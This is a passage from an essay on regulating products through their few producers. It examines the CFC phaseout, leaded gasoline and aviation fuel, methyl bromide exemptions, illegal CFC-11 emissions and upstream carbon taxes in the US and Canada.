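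Profit alone does not explain the timing either. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were already earning little in the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet in 1980 it organised against EPA's proposal. An American limit would have helped its European competitors. By 1986 the ozone hole had made both strict domestic law and an international treaty much more likely. DuPont then had to choose between kinds of regulation, and it was better off with a treaty that bound everybody and created a market for substitutes.

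Whether CFCs were a Stiglerian case depends on what the treaty is compared with. The treaty was clearly better for DuPont than a strict American rule, but it is doubtful that DuPont gained compared with having no rule at all. Falkner calls the treaty a second-best outcome for producers, who had fought regulation for over ten years, lost a profitable niche and paid a great deal to replace it. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to the higher profits that producers expected from substitutes. CFCs probably became a Stiglerian case only after the ozone hole had made some kind of rule hard to avoid.

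### Who should keep the windfall

EPA gave producers and importers their quotas for free in August 1988, while asking for advice on how to recover the resulting profits. Its officials estimated those profits at $7.2 billion, which makes sense only as a total over roughly a decade. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut would leave American firms with about 152 million kilograms a year, which would earn them about $830 million a year in rent at the maximum price rise. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the Los Angeles Times that it was "intolerable" for the companies that had damaged the ozone layer to profit from the rules to save it.

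EPA also worried that the profits would slow the phaseout. The companies best placed to invent substitutes also held the quotas, and a cheap substitute would make those quotas less valuable. If a new product lowered the scarcity price of CFCs by $1 a kilogram, DuPont would lose about $70 million a year on its quota at the 50% limit, while a company without a quota would lose nothing. FTC staff thought this would weaken the incentive to innovate but not remove it, since a producer also had to fear that a competitor would find a substitute first. They also worried that producers might hoard quotas to push up the price, and suggested that EPA keep the right to reassign unused ones.

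The staff recommended auctions, which would give the government the full value of the quotas without requiring EPA to calculate it. To set an equivalent fee, EPA would need to know each producer's costs, and producers would have reason to exaggerate them. An auction would also give firms less reason to lobby for a larger share.

Auctioning quotas need not make CFCs more expensive than giving the quotas away. A producer that could sell a free quota for $3 a kilogram will include that value in the price it charges for CFCs. Some opponents of auctions argued that producers needed the windfall from free quotas to pay for research on substitutes. FTC staff replied that if a substitute looked profitable, a company could borrow the money to develop it.

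EPA's legal authority was less clear. The Justice Department believed that EPA could hold auctions. But in a statement to the Senate on behalf of GAO, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Hembra (1989) warned that a court might regard auction charges as taxes, which only Congress can impose. In 1974 the Supreme Court had rejected the Federal Communications Commission's fee of 30 cents per subscriber on cable television companies. If EPA replaced the quotas with an auction and a court then struck down the auction, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. Hembra therefore thought it more appropriate for Congress to act.

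Congress chose to tax CFCs in a budget law passed in 1989, as the IRS's *Notice 90-8* (1989) shows, although Maxwell and Briscoe place the tax in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. According to ILSR, an American research and advocacy group, the rate in 1990 and 1991 was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the chemicals, and recycled CFCs were exempt.

That is about $3 a kilogram. If the quotas alone would have raised the price by $4, the tax took $3 of the rent and left producers with $1, without raising the price customers paid. If the quotas alone would have raised it by only $1, the tax raised the price by up to $3, and customers bought less than the limit allowed. The second case may have been common, because demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell even faster than DuPont had expected. The tax would then have reduced CFC use as well as recovering profits.

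The tax also involved many more businesses than the quotas did. More than 1,600 businesses reported the tax for 1992, according to the IRS, whereas EPA had originally given CFC quotas to only 13 firms. One likely reason is that the tax, unlike the quotas, applied to imported products containing the chemicals.

### How far the producers steered the treaty

The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs, so the decision to eliminate them came later. Falkner argues that producers influenced that decision mainly through "technological power". Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them what was feasible and how soon. Industry experts also sat on the United Nations panel that assessed the alternatives. After DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs, others found it much harder to claim that a phaseout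 was impossible.

Hoechst, the largest German producer, had a similar effect in Europe. Greenpeace and other groups had campaigned against the company since late 1987. Hoechst accepted an eventual phaseout in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and the following April it set 1995 as its target. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its sales, and it was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to act. In 1989 the Community decided to end production of the regulated CFCs by 2000, though Britain and France had earlier been reluctant. President Bush announced the same goal for the United States a day later, provided that safe substitutes were available.

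Governments wrote the 2000 deadline into the treaty in London in June 1990. The European Community had wanted 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000, and Falkner attributes much of the difference to what Hoechst and DuPont thought they could manage. Developing countries were another obstacle. Rich countries had used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and consumption in poorer ones was growing quickly. According to the Clinton White House, the original treaty had given ten extra years to comply to countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. In London the rich countries also agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

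The producers won some of the disputes over the treaty and American law and lost others, as Falkner and Maxwell and Briscoe describe.

| Issue | What producers wanted | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing substitutes to developing countries (1990) | No compulsory licences | No compulsory licences |
| HCFCs in the London agreement (1990) | No early phaseout | A non-binding goal of 2040, or 2020 if possible |
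| Methyl chloroform, an ozone-depleting solvent (1990) | To keep it out of the treaty | A phaseout |
| HCFCs in American law (1990) | No ban | Limits, with an eventual ban on HCFC-22 |
| HCFCs in the Vienna agreement (1995) | Time to recover their investment | An end by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |

Producers had the most success with HCFCs in the treaty negotiations, where governments worried that companies would not invest in a substitute that might soon be illegal. They had the least control where their customers had other options. The European spray-can industry first expected to use HCFC-22, but some firms began advertising "ozone friendly" cans without any ozone-depleting gas. Within about two years the industry had switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs, and chemical companies lost that market altogether.

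Electronics firms were a bigger surprise, because chemical companies had said that the CFC-113 these firms used to clean circuit boards would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural materials. Other electronics companies used water-based cleaners or changed their processes so that the boards did not need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. These companies never bought the replacement DuPont had hoped to sell them, and CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

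Refrigerator and air-conditioner manufacturers had long relied on the chemical companies and mostly waited for them to provide a substitute for CFCs. Worldwide use of ozone-depleting chemicals for cooling rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to 480,000 in 1990. The chemical companies kept most of this market, especially in large commercial systems. In Germany, however, Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer on a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. This was a serious setback for Hoechst, which had planned to sell HFCs.

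By 1993 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, planned to stop making them sooner than some of its customers wanted. It intended to end production at the end of 1994, but the air conditioners in existing American cars still needed CFCs. The carmakers lobbied for more time, and the government, afraid of angering drivers, asked DuPont to continue for another year.

### What depended on there being few producers

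The number of producers can't explain DuPont's reversal, since the industry was about as concentrated in 1980, when it resisted EPA, as in 1986. The few companies that later helped the treaty had first used their money and contacts to delay it. But having so few producers made the transition easier once they wanted it.

A full set of toxicity tests on a CFC substitute, including the effects of lifelong exposure, could take three or four years. In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test the substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects instead of each repeating the work. They still competed to develop and sell the substitutes. By 1989 DuPont was spending more than $45 million a year on them, and Allied-Signal planned to spend more than $250 million on CFC research over ten years.

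Cooperation also let the producers control information. In December 1987 EPA asked the seven domestic makers of CFCs and halons for test results, and two did not provide them despite repeated requests. One eventually told EPA to ask the head of the joint toxicity programme, whose rules barred members from releasing results individually unless the law required it.

Having few producers also made persuasion easier. Steed could approach the other large producers through their trade association, and DuPont's announcement affected the plans of every customer that relied on the company. Three companies had 83% of the American CFC quotas in 1988. If thousands of firms had made CFCs, one firm's withdrawal would have reduced supply very little. Quota rents depended less directly on there being few producers, because any legal limit on supply can create them, even when thousands of firms share the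 quotas. But a few firms could more easily see how much they stood to gain and lobby for favourable terms.

None of this gave the producers a substitute or reduced their profits on CFCs. The substitutes came from chemistry and from 1970s research that DuPont had abandoned. The loss of the spray-can market had weakened the CFC business. The electronics industry, which had many more firms than the chemical industry, cut its use of CFC-113 quickly because it could clean circuit boards in other ways.

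The cost to customers also mattered. If CFCs had made up a fifth of the cost of a refrigerator, a substitute at five times the price would have raised the total cost by 80%, and one at ten times the price by 180%. Refrigerator makers and their customers would then have had good reason to fight the treaty, even if DuPont supported it.

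## Where few producers were not enough: leaded fuel, methyl bromide and illegal CFC-11

The CFC phaseout sped up once the largest producers had something else to sell. Even fewer companies made the lead additive for gasoline, but the main alternative was a different way of refining oil, which would earn them nothing. They defended lead for about half a century.

### How the makers defended lead

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it. That October five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the compound. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and Ethyl suspended sales while the US Surgeon General investigated. His committee examined about 250 men and reported in 1926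 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might appear with wider use and asked the government to continue the research. Sales resumed, but the government did not continue the research.

The industry paid for the research instead. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded by Ethyl, GM and DuPont, and the companies could review its findings before publication. For about 40 years it produced most of the American evidence on lead from gasoline. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed and excreted lead, and that it was harmless below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5. To show that lead in the body was natural, Kehoe had tested Mexican villagers who lived far from cars, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

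In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. He soon lost research funding from the Public Health Service and the oil industry. A few firms had protected a large market by funding a single laboratory, which cost very little compared with their sales and reached conclusions that benefited each of them.

The alliance weakened when its members' interests diverged. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to a small group of investors in 1962, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. By 1970 GM no longer earned money from lead and wanted unleaded fuel, because lead would ruin the catalytic converters it planned to fit to its cars.

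### Why the American rule applied to refineries

EPA could have given quotas to the four makers of lead additives, as it later did with CFC producers, but its 1973 rule limited the lead that each refinery used. Regulating refineries had several advantages. The health risk depended on how much lead American cars burned, while the additive makers also exported. EPA was already requiring refiners and filling stations to supply unleaded gasoline for new cars. A quota on the four makers would also have raised the price of lead additives and given the extra profit to the companies that were fighting the rule.

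EPA still made use of the small number of additive makers. They had to report how much lead they shipped to each refinery, so the agency could compare four sets of sales records with what a few hundred refineries claimed to have used.

Ethyl and other companies sued. They won before a three-judge panel, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four. It decided that EPA could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving that gasoline had poisoned particular people. The lawsuit was one reason the first limits took effect four years late.

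Without lead, a refinery has to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock, by processing the oil more. This takes expensive equipment that costs less per gallon in a large plant, so small refineries lost more than large ones when they gave up lead. There were also many small refineries, partly because federal oil price controls in the 1970s had subsidised their crude oil, and they were spread over many congressional districts.

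Congress gave small refiners extra time in 1977. Until October 1982, most refineries faced a limit of 0.5 grams of lead a gallon, but a small company's refinery could use between 0.8 and 2.65 grams, with the highest limit for the smallest refineries.

In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to relax the rule. That December EPA's administrator, Anne Gorsuch, led executives of Thriftway, a small refiner in New Mexico, to believe that she would not penalise them for breaking it. But the cost of complying had begun to divide the industry, and in 1982 EPA made the rule stricter with support from much of it. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics of the phasedown, explains that the public strongly opposed deregulation, and that refiners who had already paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel did not want competitors to avoid the expense.

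The old limit was also flawed because it applied to the average of all the gasoline a refinery made, including unleaded. If 60% of its output was unleaded, a refinery could put 1.25 grams in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. As new cars replaced old ones, the permitted amount in each leaded gallon would have kept rising. The 1982 rule therefore counted only leaded gallons.

### Trading lead credits

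From late 1982 a refinery that used less lead than its limit could sell the difference as credits. Suppose two refineries each make 50 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, under a limit of 1.1 grams a gallon, so each may use 55 million grams. The large one has modern equipment and needs only 0.8 grams a gallon, or 40 million grams, which leaves 15 million to sell. The small one needs 1.4 grams a gallon, or 70 million, and is 15 million short. If credits cost a cent a gram, the small refinery can comply for $150,000, or 0.3 cents a gallon, while it decides whether to buy new equipment or close. Together the two use 110 million grams, the same as if each had used exactly its limit.

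In 1985 the EPA also let refiners save credits for use until the end of 1987. A refinery that used 0.6 grams a gallon in early 1985, when the limit was 1.1, could save enough credits in one quarter to use 0.2 grams a gallon for five quarters, at the same output, after the limit fell to 0.1 in 1986. This gave refineries that could cut lead cheaply a reason to do so early and gave the others more time.

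Newell and Rogers estimate that letting refineries trade and save lead credits cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar limits without trading or saving, and that the cost of arranging trades offset little of this benefit. Kerr and Newell's *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, a study of refineries from 1971 to 1995, found that stricter limits encouraged refineries to install octane-raising equipment, and that trading directed this investment towards the refineries that could do it most cheaply.

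Trading attracted hundreds of new participants, including small firms that diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol and claimed credits for the extra gallons. EPA had trouble checking their reports. Even so, by 1988 refiners used less than 1% as much lead in gasoline as in 1970, the peak year, according to the Federal Register (1996). The American phasedown finished quickly once it began. Its late start was mostly due to the additive makers' long control of the science and the lawsuit that followed.

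### Octel's bribes and the end of leaded road fuel

The American rule still allowed companies to sell lead additives abroad, and no treaty limited the trade as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Ethyl and DuPont eventually stopped making them. Octel, a British manufacturer renamed Innospec in 2006, became the last large producer and kept selling to poorer countries.

Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010 to defrauding the United Nations and bribing Iraqi officials. According to the Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*, a subsidiary paid or promised at least $4 million to Saddam Hussein's government for contracts under the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and other supplies. The subsidiary raised its prices by about 10% to cover the cost. After the programme ended, Innospec paid or promised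 more than $1.5 million to officials of the Iraqi oil ministry. It also admitted paying Indonesian officials about $2.9 million in bribes.

Innospec used some of the money to block a substitute, paying Iraqi officials $150,000 in 2006 to keep a rival additive out of the country's refineries. SEC (2010), a release from the US financial regulator, identifies the rival as MMT, a manganese compound, and alleges that the bribes ensured MMT failed a field test. Other payments supported sales in Indonesia while that country was planning to switch to unleaded fuel.

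Innospec was the only maker left, so no competitor could free-ride on its efforts. Its customers were state-owned refineries, where a few officials could decide for the whole country. The SEC calculated that Innospec made about $6.3 million in illicit payments and earned about $177 million in revenue and $60 million in profit from the corrupt contracts. Innospec settled with American and British authorities for $40.2 million, about two-thirds of the profit, because the SEC accepted that it could not afford more. Its former chief executive and its former sales director, David Turner, later pleaded guilty in Britain, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*.

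More than 100 countries still sold leaded road fuel in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. The last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, 35 years after the United States had cut its lead limit to 0.1 grams a gallon. The bribes probably explain only part of the delay. Many countries had old refineries that needed costly upgrades, a problem small American refiners had also faced.

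### Leaded aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, while airliners burn jet fuel, which contains no lead. The standard leaded fuel, 100LL ("low lead"), may contain up to 2.12 grams of lead a gallon, about 21 times the 1986 limit for leaded car fuel. About 190,000 aircraft in the United States use leaded fuel, and they produce about 70% of the lead entering the country's air, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

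Innospec makes all of the world's tetraethyl lead at one plant in Britain and exports all of it in an additive for aviation fuel, according to *Background document for tetraethyllead* (2025) by HSE, the British safety regulator. Leaded aviation fuel was still legal in the United States, the European Union and Britain in late 2026, even though having a single producer should make tetraethyl lead very easy to regulate.

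The American ban of 1996 covers only road vehicles. According to GovInfo, EPA formally found in October 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers public health, which obliges EPA to propose emission standards and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set standards for the fuel. EPA's web page *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft* describes the emission standards as still in development. A 2024 law aims to end leaded aviation fuel by 2030, but the FAA requires that airports receiving federal grants keep selling it until replacements are widely available (FAA, 2026). California will ban sales from 2031. Bills for earlier bans failed in New Mexico and Washington, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026).

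In the European Union, companies need permission to use tetraethyl lead. The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) allows Shell's Dutch refinery to blend it into aviation fuel until April 2032, because no suitable alternative was available. British regulators have proposed a similar permit system but expect it to do little to end the use of leaded fuel. The system would probably draw one application, from Innospec, and would not cover imported aviation fuel, which contains too little of the compound to need a permit.

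Three companies or partnerships are developing 100-octane replacements. The table mostly follows *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, an article from AOPA, the American pilots' association.

| Fuel | Developer | Approval by autumn 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications Inc. | Since 2022, all airplanes with spark-ignition engines, if the owner buys a certificate | Helicopters and an industry production standard |
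| 100R | Swift Fuels | More than 1,600 aircraft models, also by certificate, and an industry production standard | More high-compression engines, and approval without individual certificates, expected in 2027 |
| UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | A standard for testing only | End of full-scale testing, then approval expected in 2027 |

None of the three can simply replace 100LL, because almost every aircraft will need at least new labels and paperwork, and some may need engine changes. Each can be mixed with 100LL, but the developers do not support mixing the new fuels with one another. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, notes that the FAA has not said how many airports must sell unleaded fuel before leaded fuel can be phased out. The agency expects to publish a full schedule only after late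 2027. Its target for ending leaded fuel is still 2030, or 2032 in Alaska.

Approval has not led to many sales. Only 212 American airports offered any unleaded aviation fuel in mid-2026. G100UL was on sale at four, according to *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a pilot's blog post (Papaefstathiou, 2026). Some aircraft owners have complained that G100UL damages paint and fuel tank sealant. Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years and about 24 gallons of unleaded.

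Papaefstathiou thinks that institutions looking after their own short-term interests, rather than chemistry, kept aviation gasoline leaded. In 1995 an engine manufacturer accepted an unleaded fuel that would have suited most of the fleet, but nobody sold it in the United States. He has a point, but many airports have only one tank for aviation gasoline. If 70% of aircraft can use an unleaded fuel and all of them can use leaded 100LL, an airport with one tank will stock 100LL. The aircraft that need high octane also fly the most. By a common industry estimate, they are about 30% of the fleet and burn about 70% of the fuel. The users without a substitute therefore largely determine what everyone else buys.

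Europe may be moving faster. AVweb's *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* lists eight airports that sell 100R, which one distributor says costs slightly less than 100LL. Leaded fuel could also end without a ban, because only one company, Innospec, makes the tetraethyl lead it needs. Innospec has told the pilots' association that it will keep making it until at least 2030 but wants to leave the business, according to AVweb's *Innospec Wants To Discontinue Producing Tetraethyl Lead (TEL) By 2030*. The process corrodes the equipment, so the company has to decide years ahead whether to replace it. If it doesn't, extending the deadline later might not bring the product back.

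### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Farmers inject methyl bromide, a gas, into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Some of it escapes and destroys ozone, so governments added it to the Montreal Protocol in 1992. A few companies made it, as with CFCs. The main American producers were Great Lakes Chemical, which owned most of Octel until 1998, and Albemarle, which Ethyl had spun off in 1994.

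Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, argues that the makers of methyl bromide, unlike the CFC producers, had no substitutes to profit from. Their representatives sat on the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, where they and many users fought to have the committee's first report, in 1994, conclude that there were no alternatives. Governments nevertheless agreed in 1997 that rich countries would stop using the chemical by 2005, apart from exempted uses.

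The exemption rules for methyl bromide were much looser than those for CFCs. A government could exempt a use of CFCs, such as in asthma inhalers, only if it was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government could nominate a use, such as growing strawberries, if it judged that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption".

The expert committee reported in 1998 that alternatives to methyl bromide existed for 95% of uses, and in 2003 that they were practical and affordable for all strawberries and tomatoes. The United States relied instead on studies by agricultural economists at the University of California, Davis, partly paid for by the California Strawberry Commission. These found that some growers would lose money and market share. Other economists whom Gareau cites thought growers would bear only a fraction of the costs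 first estimated. When governments resisted the American request in 2003, the US delegation warned that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements.

The first two figures in the table come from Gareau, and the rest are rounded from later approvals. The United States used about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, the base year.

| Year | American exemptions (tonnes) | Share of 1991 use |
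|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Almost 10,000 | Under 40% |
| 2007 | Over 5,000 | At least 20% |
| 2010 | About 3,200 | 13% |
| 2013 | About 560 | 2% |
| 2016 | About 235 | 1% |

The Montreal Protocol required the United States to cut methyl bromide by 70% by 2003, which left about 7,700 tonnes a year. Use was supposed to end in 2005, but the US exemptions for that year were larger than 7,700 tonnes, although growers took part of the exempted amount from stockpiles. In 2007 the European Union had the next-largest exemptions after the United States, at only 700 tonnes.

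Growers had more at stake than most CFC users. Suppose a strawberry field brings in $40,000 an acre and costs $36,000 to farm. A 10% fall in yield would wipe out the profit, even if the alternative fumigant were cheap. A refrigerator maker could add 1% or 2% to its price, but a grower could not raise prices if competitors elsewhere kept their yields. The growers were also well organised. State law requires California's strawberry growers to fund their commission, which prevents free-riding. Olson said some large groups solve the problem through this kind of compulsion.

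Gareau suspected that competition from China, which grew strawberries with very little methyl bromide, had more to do with labour and land costs than with the fumigant. He expected future phaseouts to be slow at best. American exemptions shrank nearly every year after he wrote, and the last ones for growing crops covered 2016. But the treaty never limited the use of methyl bromide to treat goods and shipments for pests, which still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

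### Smuggled CFCs

The end of American CFC production led to smuggling. Millions of cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12, and factories in Russia, China and India kept making it, legally or not. By 1995 the American tax on it was $5.35 a pound, so anyone who smuggled in a 30-pound cylinder saved about $160 in tax alone. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s ran from 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year. Officials in Miami said illegal drugs were the only more valuable contraband.

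Smugglers claimed that new CFCs were recycled, which the treaty allowed, or that a shipment was only passing through the country. Customs officers could not easily tell new gas from recycled gas. Prosecutions helped, as did factory closures and the gradual scrapping of the old cars. Donor governments paid Russia's seven plants to stop production in 2000, and China agreed to end its own in 2007.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

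By 2010 almost no country could legally make CFCs, so the treaty's records showed practically no production. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably making CFC-11.

Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from how fast the amount in the air falls. The air held roughly 5 million tonnes, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroyed about 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the stock falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it falls by only 30,000, emissions must have been 70,000. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so some emissions are expected, but they should decline. Montzka's group found that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

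The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source but not to a particular country. Another group, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used frequent measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 rose briefly at these stations when the wind came from a polluting region, and the group used weather models to trace where that air had been. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from western China, India and many other regions well enough to locate the rest.

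In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had told it they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam for buildings and refrigerators. CFC-11 made good foam cheaply, and its legal replacement, HCFC-141b, had become more expensive after China began to limit it in 2013. The phaseout of one ozone-depleting chemical therefore probably revived demand for another.

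Small plants can make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and hydrofluoric acid. A hidden plant could supply China's thousands of small foam makers and move if inspectors came near. The government checked more than 1,000 firms in 2018 and found only about ten using CFC-11, far too few to account for the emissions. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted a foam company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than two years, fined it 700,000 yuan and sent its manager to prison for ten months.

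Carbon tetrachloride, from which CFC-11 is made, is a by-product of a small number of chemical plants, so China also installed monitoring equipment there to catch diversions. Together, the enforcement measures seem to have worked quickly. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year, near their level before 2013. The drop in China accounted for roughly 60% of the global drop, with a wide margin of error.

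The violation had lasted about six years before anyone published evidence of it. Factories had also put much of the illegal CFC-11 into foam, which will leak it for decades.

### What a rule on producers needs

These cases suggest that a rule on a few producers works when every important use has a substitute, users have little power to win exemptions, and nobody can easily make the product elsewhere. Leaded aviation fuel fails the first condition. Methyl bromide had substitutes for most uses, but the growers who used it could win exemptions. Foam makers using CFC-11 had a legal alternative and little political influence, but the chemical could easily be made elsewhere.

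The conditions also affect one another. A better substitute for methyl bromide would weaken the growers' case for exemptions, and a cheaper substitute for CFC-11 would leave smugglers with fewer customers. Politically weak users are not always easier to regulate. Strawberry growers asked for exemptions in public, and governments could count the tonnes they received. Small foam makers could not expect an exemption, so some bought CFC-11 secretly, and it took air samples to discover this.

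## Fossil fuels: few large producers, billions of users

Governments dealt with CFCs and leaded gasoline by regulating chemical companies and refineries instead of users. The popular explanation for slow climate policy, that billions of people burn fuel and no government can police them all, therefore holds only if no stage of the fossil fuel supply chain has few enough firms to regulate.

### Who supplies the carbon

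Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute set up the Carbon Majors database in 2013, and the British think tank InfluenceMap now publishes it. The database uses each company's output of coal, oil, gas and cement to calculate the resulting carbon dioxide. Most of this comes from customers burning the fuel. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil carbon emissions, down from 36 in 2023 and 38 five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. Ives, Wade and Rekker (2024) attribute 80% of fossil fuel and cement emissions since 2016 to 57 producers. Carbon Majors traces 69% of all such emissions since 1750 to 180 producers.

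Fossil fuels have far fewer producers than users, but the industry is still much less concentrated than the CFC industry was. If 32 equal firms shared half the market, each would have about 1.6%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would then be at most about 160, equivalent to more than 60 equal firms, while American CFC producers were equivalent to 3.4. Real companies differ in size, which raises the index, but no single company could come close to ending the supply by leaving the business.

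State-owned companies made up 17 of the 20 largest producers in 2024, led by Saudi Aramco, and ExxonMobil was the largest investor-owned company, according to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions*. Climate Attribution's *Carbon Majors* (2026), a summary of the latest update, reports that state-owned companies accounted for over 50% of fossil emissions and that their emissions rose.

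A government can easily enforce a limit on a company it owns by ordering it to produce less, so the cost of enforcement doesn't explain why such governments resist limits. But a government may depend on the company's income to pay for public services. Most of the governments that control these companies opposed a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels at the UN climate conference in November 2025, according to Earth.Org's *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* (2026).

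### Fewer than 3,000 taxpayers

An importing country can't regulate a foreign producer such as Saudi Aramco, but it can regulate the fuel once it arrives. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) estimated in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* that the United States could tax 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points, and almost 90% at modest extra cost.

| Fuel | Share of US emissions (2006) | Where to collect the tax | Collection points |
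|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 34% | Refineries | 146 |
| Coal | 29% | Mines | 1,438 |
| Natural gas | 16% | The largest well operators | 500 |
| Imported natural gas | Included above | Pipelines and terminals at the border | 55 |

These add up to 2,139, not counting importers of coal and refined oil products. The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles at the time. It also had almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest operators produced more than 93% of the gas. The number of coal mines has since fallen below 600, so the total would be smaller today.

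Governments can collect the tax this far upstream because a fuel's carbon content predicts its emissions almost perfectly. A tonne of a given coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it burns, although its sulphur emissions can vary from plant to plant. The main exceptions are products that nobody burns, such as asphalt, and carbon that a plant captures and stores underground. Metcalf and Weisbach would give credits for these.

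With the costs assumed in the earlier enforcement formula, a tax on 3,000 firms would cost $17 million a year to run. It would cover about 5.6 billion tonnes of emissions, so enforcement would cost about a third of a cent a tonne. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, enforcement would cost little compared with a tax of $50 a tonne.

Some of the remaining 20% of emissions are harder to regulate than others. Cement came from 116 plants owned by 39 companies, and there were about 1,800 operating landfills, so the government could include both. Nitrous oxide from farm soil is as hard to measure and tax as fertiliser runoff.

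Trade is the main way to avoid a domestic carbon tax. If a steelmaker moved its furnaces to a country without one, the United States would import the steel and the emissions would continue elsewhere. Metcalf and Weisbach proposed a tax on such imports, based on average emissions for each product, with a lower rate for firms that could prove they were cleaner. This is harder to administer than the tax on fuel because customs officers can't tell what powered a furnace by inspecting the steel.

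Having many users therefore doesn't by itself make carbon dioxide impossible to regulate. Users still bear the cost of a tax collected upstream. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $50 a tonne would add about 44 cents to its price, whether the government collected it from refineries or drivers. Metcalf and Weisbach left political concessions out of their design and expected fuel companies to advertise how much of the price was tax.

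### Canada's two carbon prices

Canada's federal government tried something close to this from 2019, charging fuel producers and importers for the carbon in gasoline, diesel, natural gas and other fuels, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition*. The price started at C$20 a tonne and reached C$80 by 2024, or nearly 18 cents on a litre of gasoline. The government returned most of the money to households in equal payments, so families that used little fuel generally got back more than they paid.

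The charge was cheap to collect but easy to campaign against. Many Canadians called it the "consumer carbon tax", and the Conservative opposition promised for years to "axe the tax". *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) found that Canadians substantially underestimated their rebates. Telling people the correct amount did not increase support and may have reduced it, especially among Conservative voters. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and soon ended the charge, effective 1 April.

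He kept the carbon price for large industrial plants. Under the federal scheme, a plant pays only for emissions above a standard set for its output. Suppose a cement works releases 1 million tonnes a year and the standard allows 900,000. At C$95 a tonne, the price for 2026, the plant owes C$9.5 million, an average of C$9.50 per tonne emitted. But cutting a tonne still saves it the full C$95. Drivers paid the full price on every litre and got their money back in a separate payment, which many of them didn't connect with the charge.

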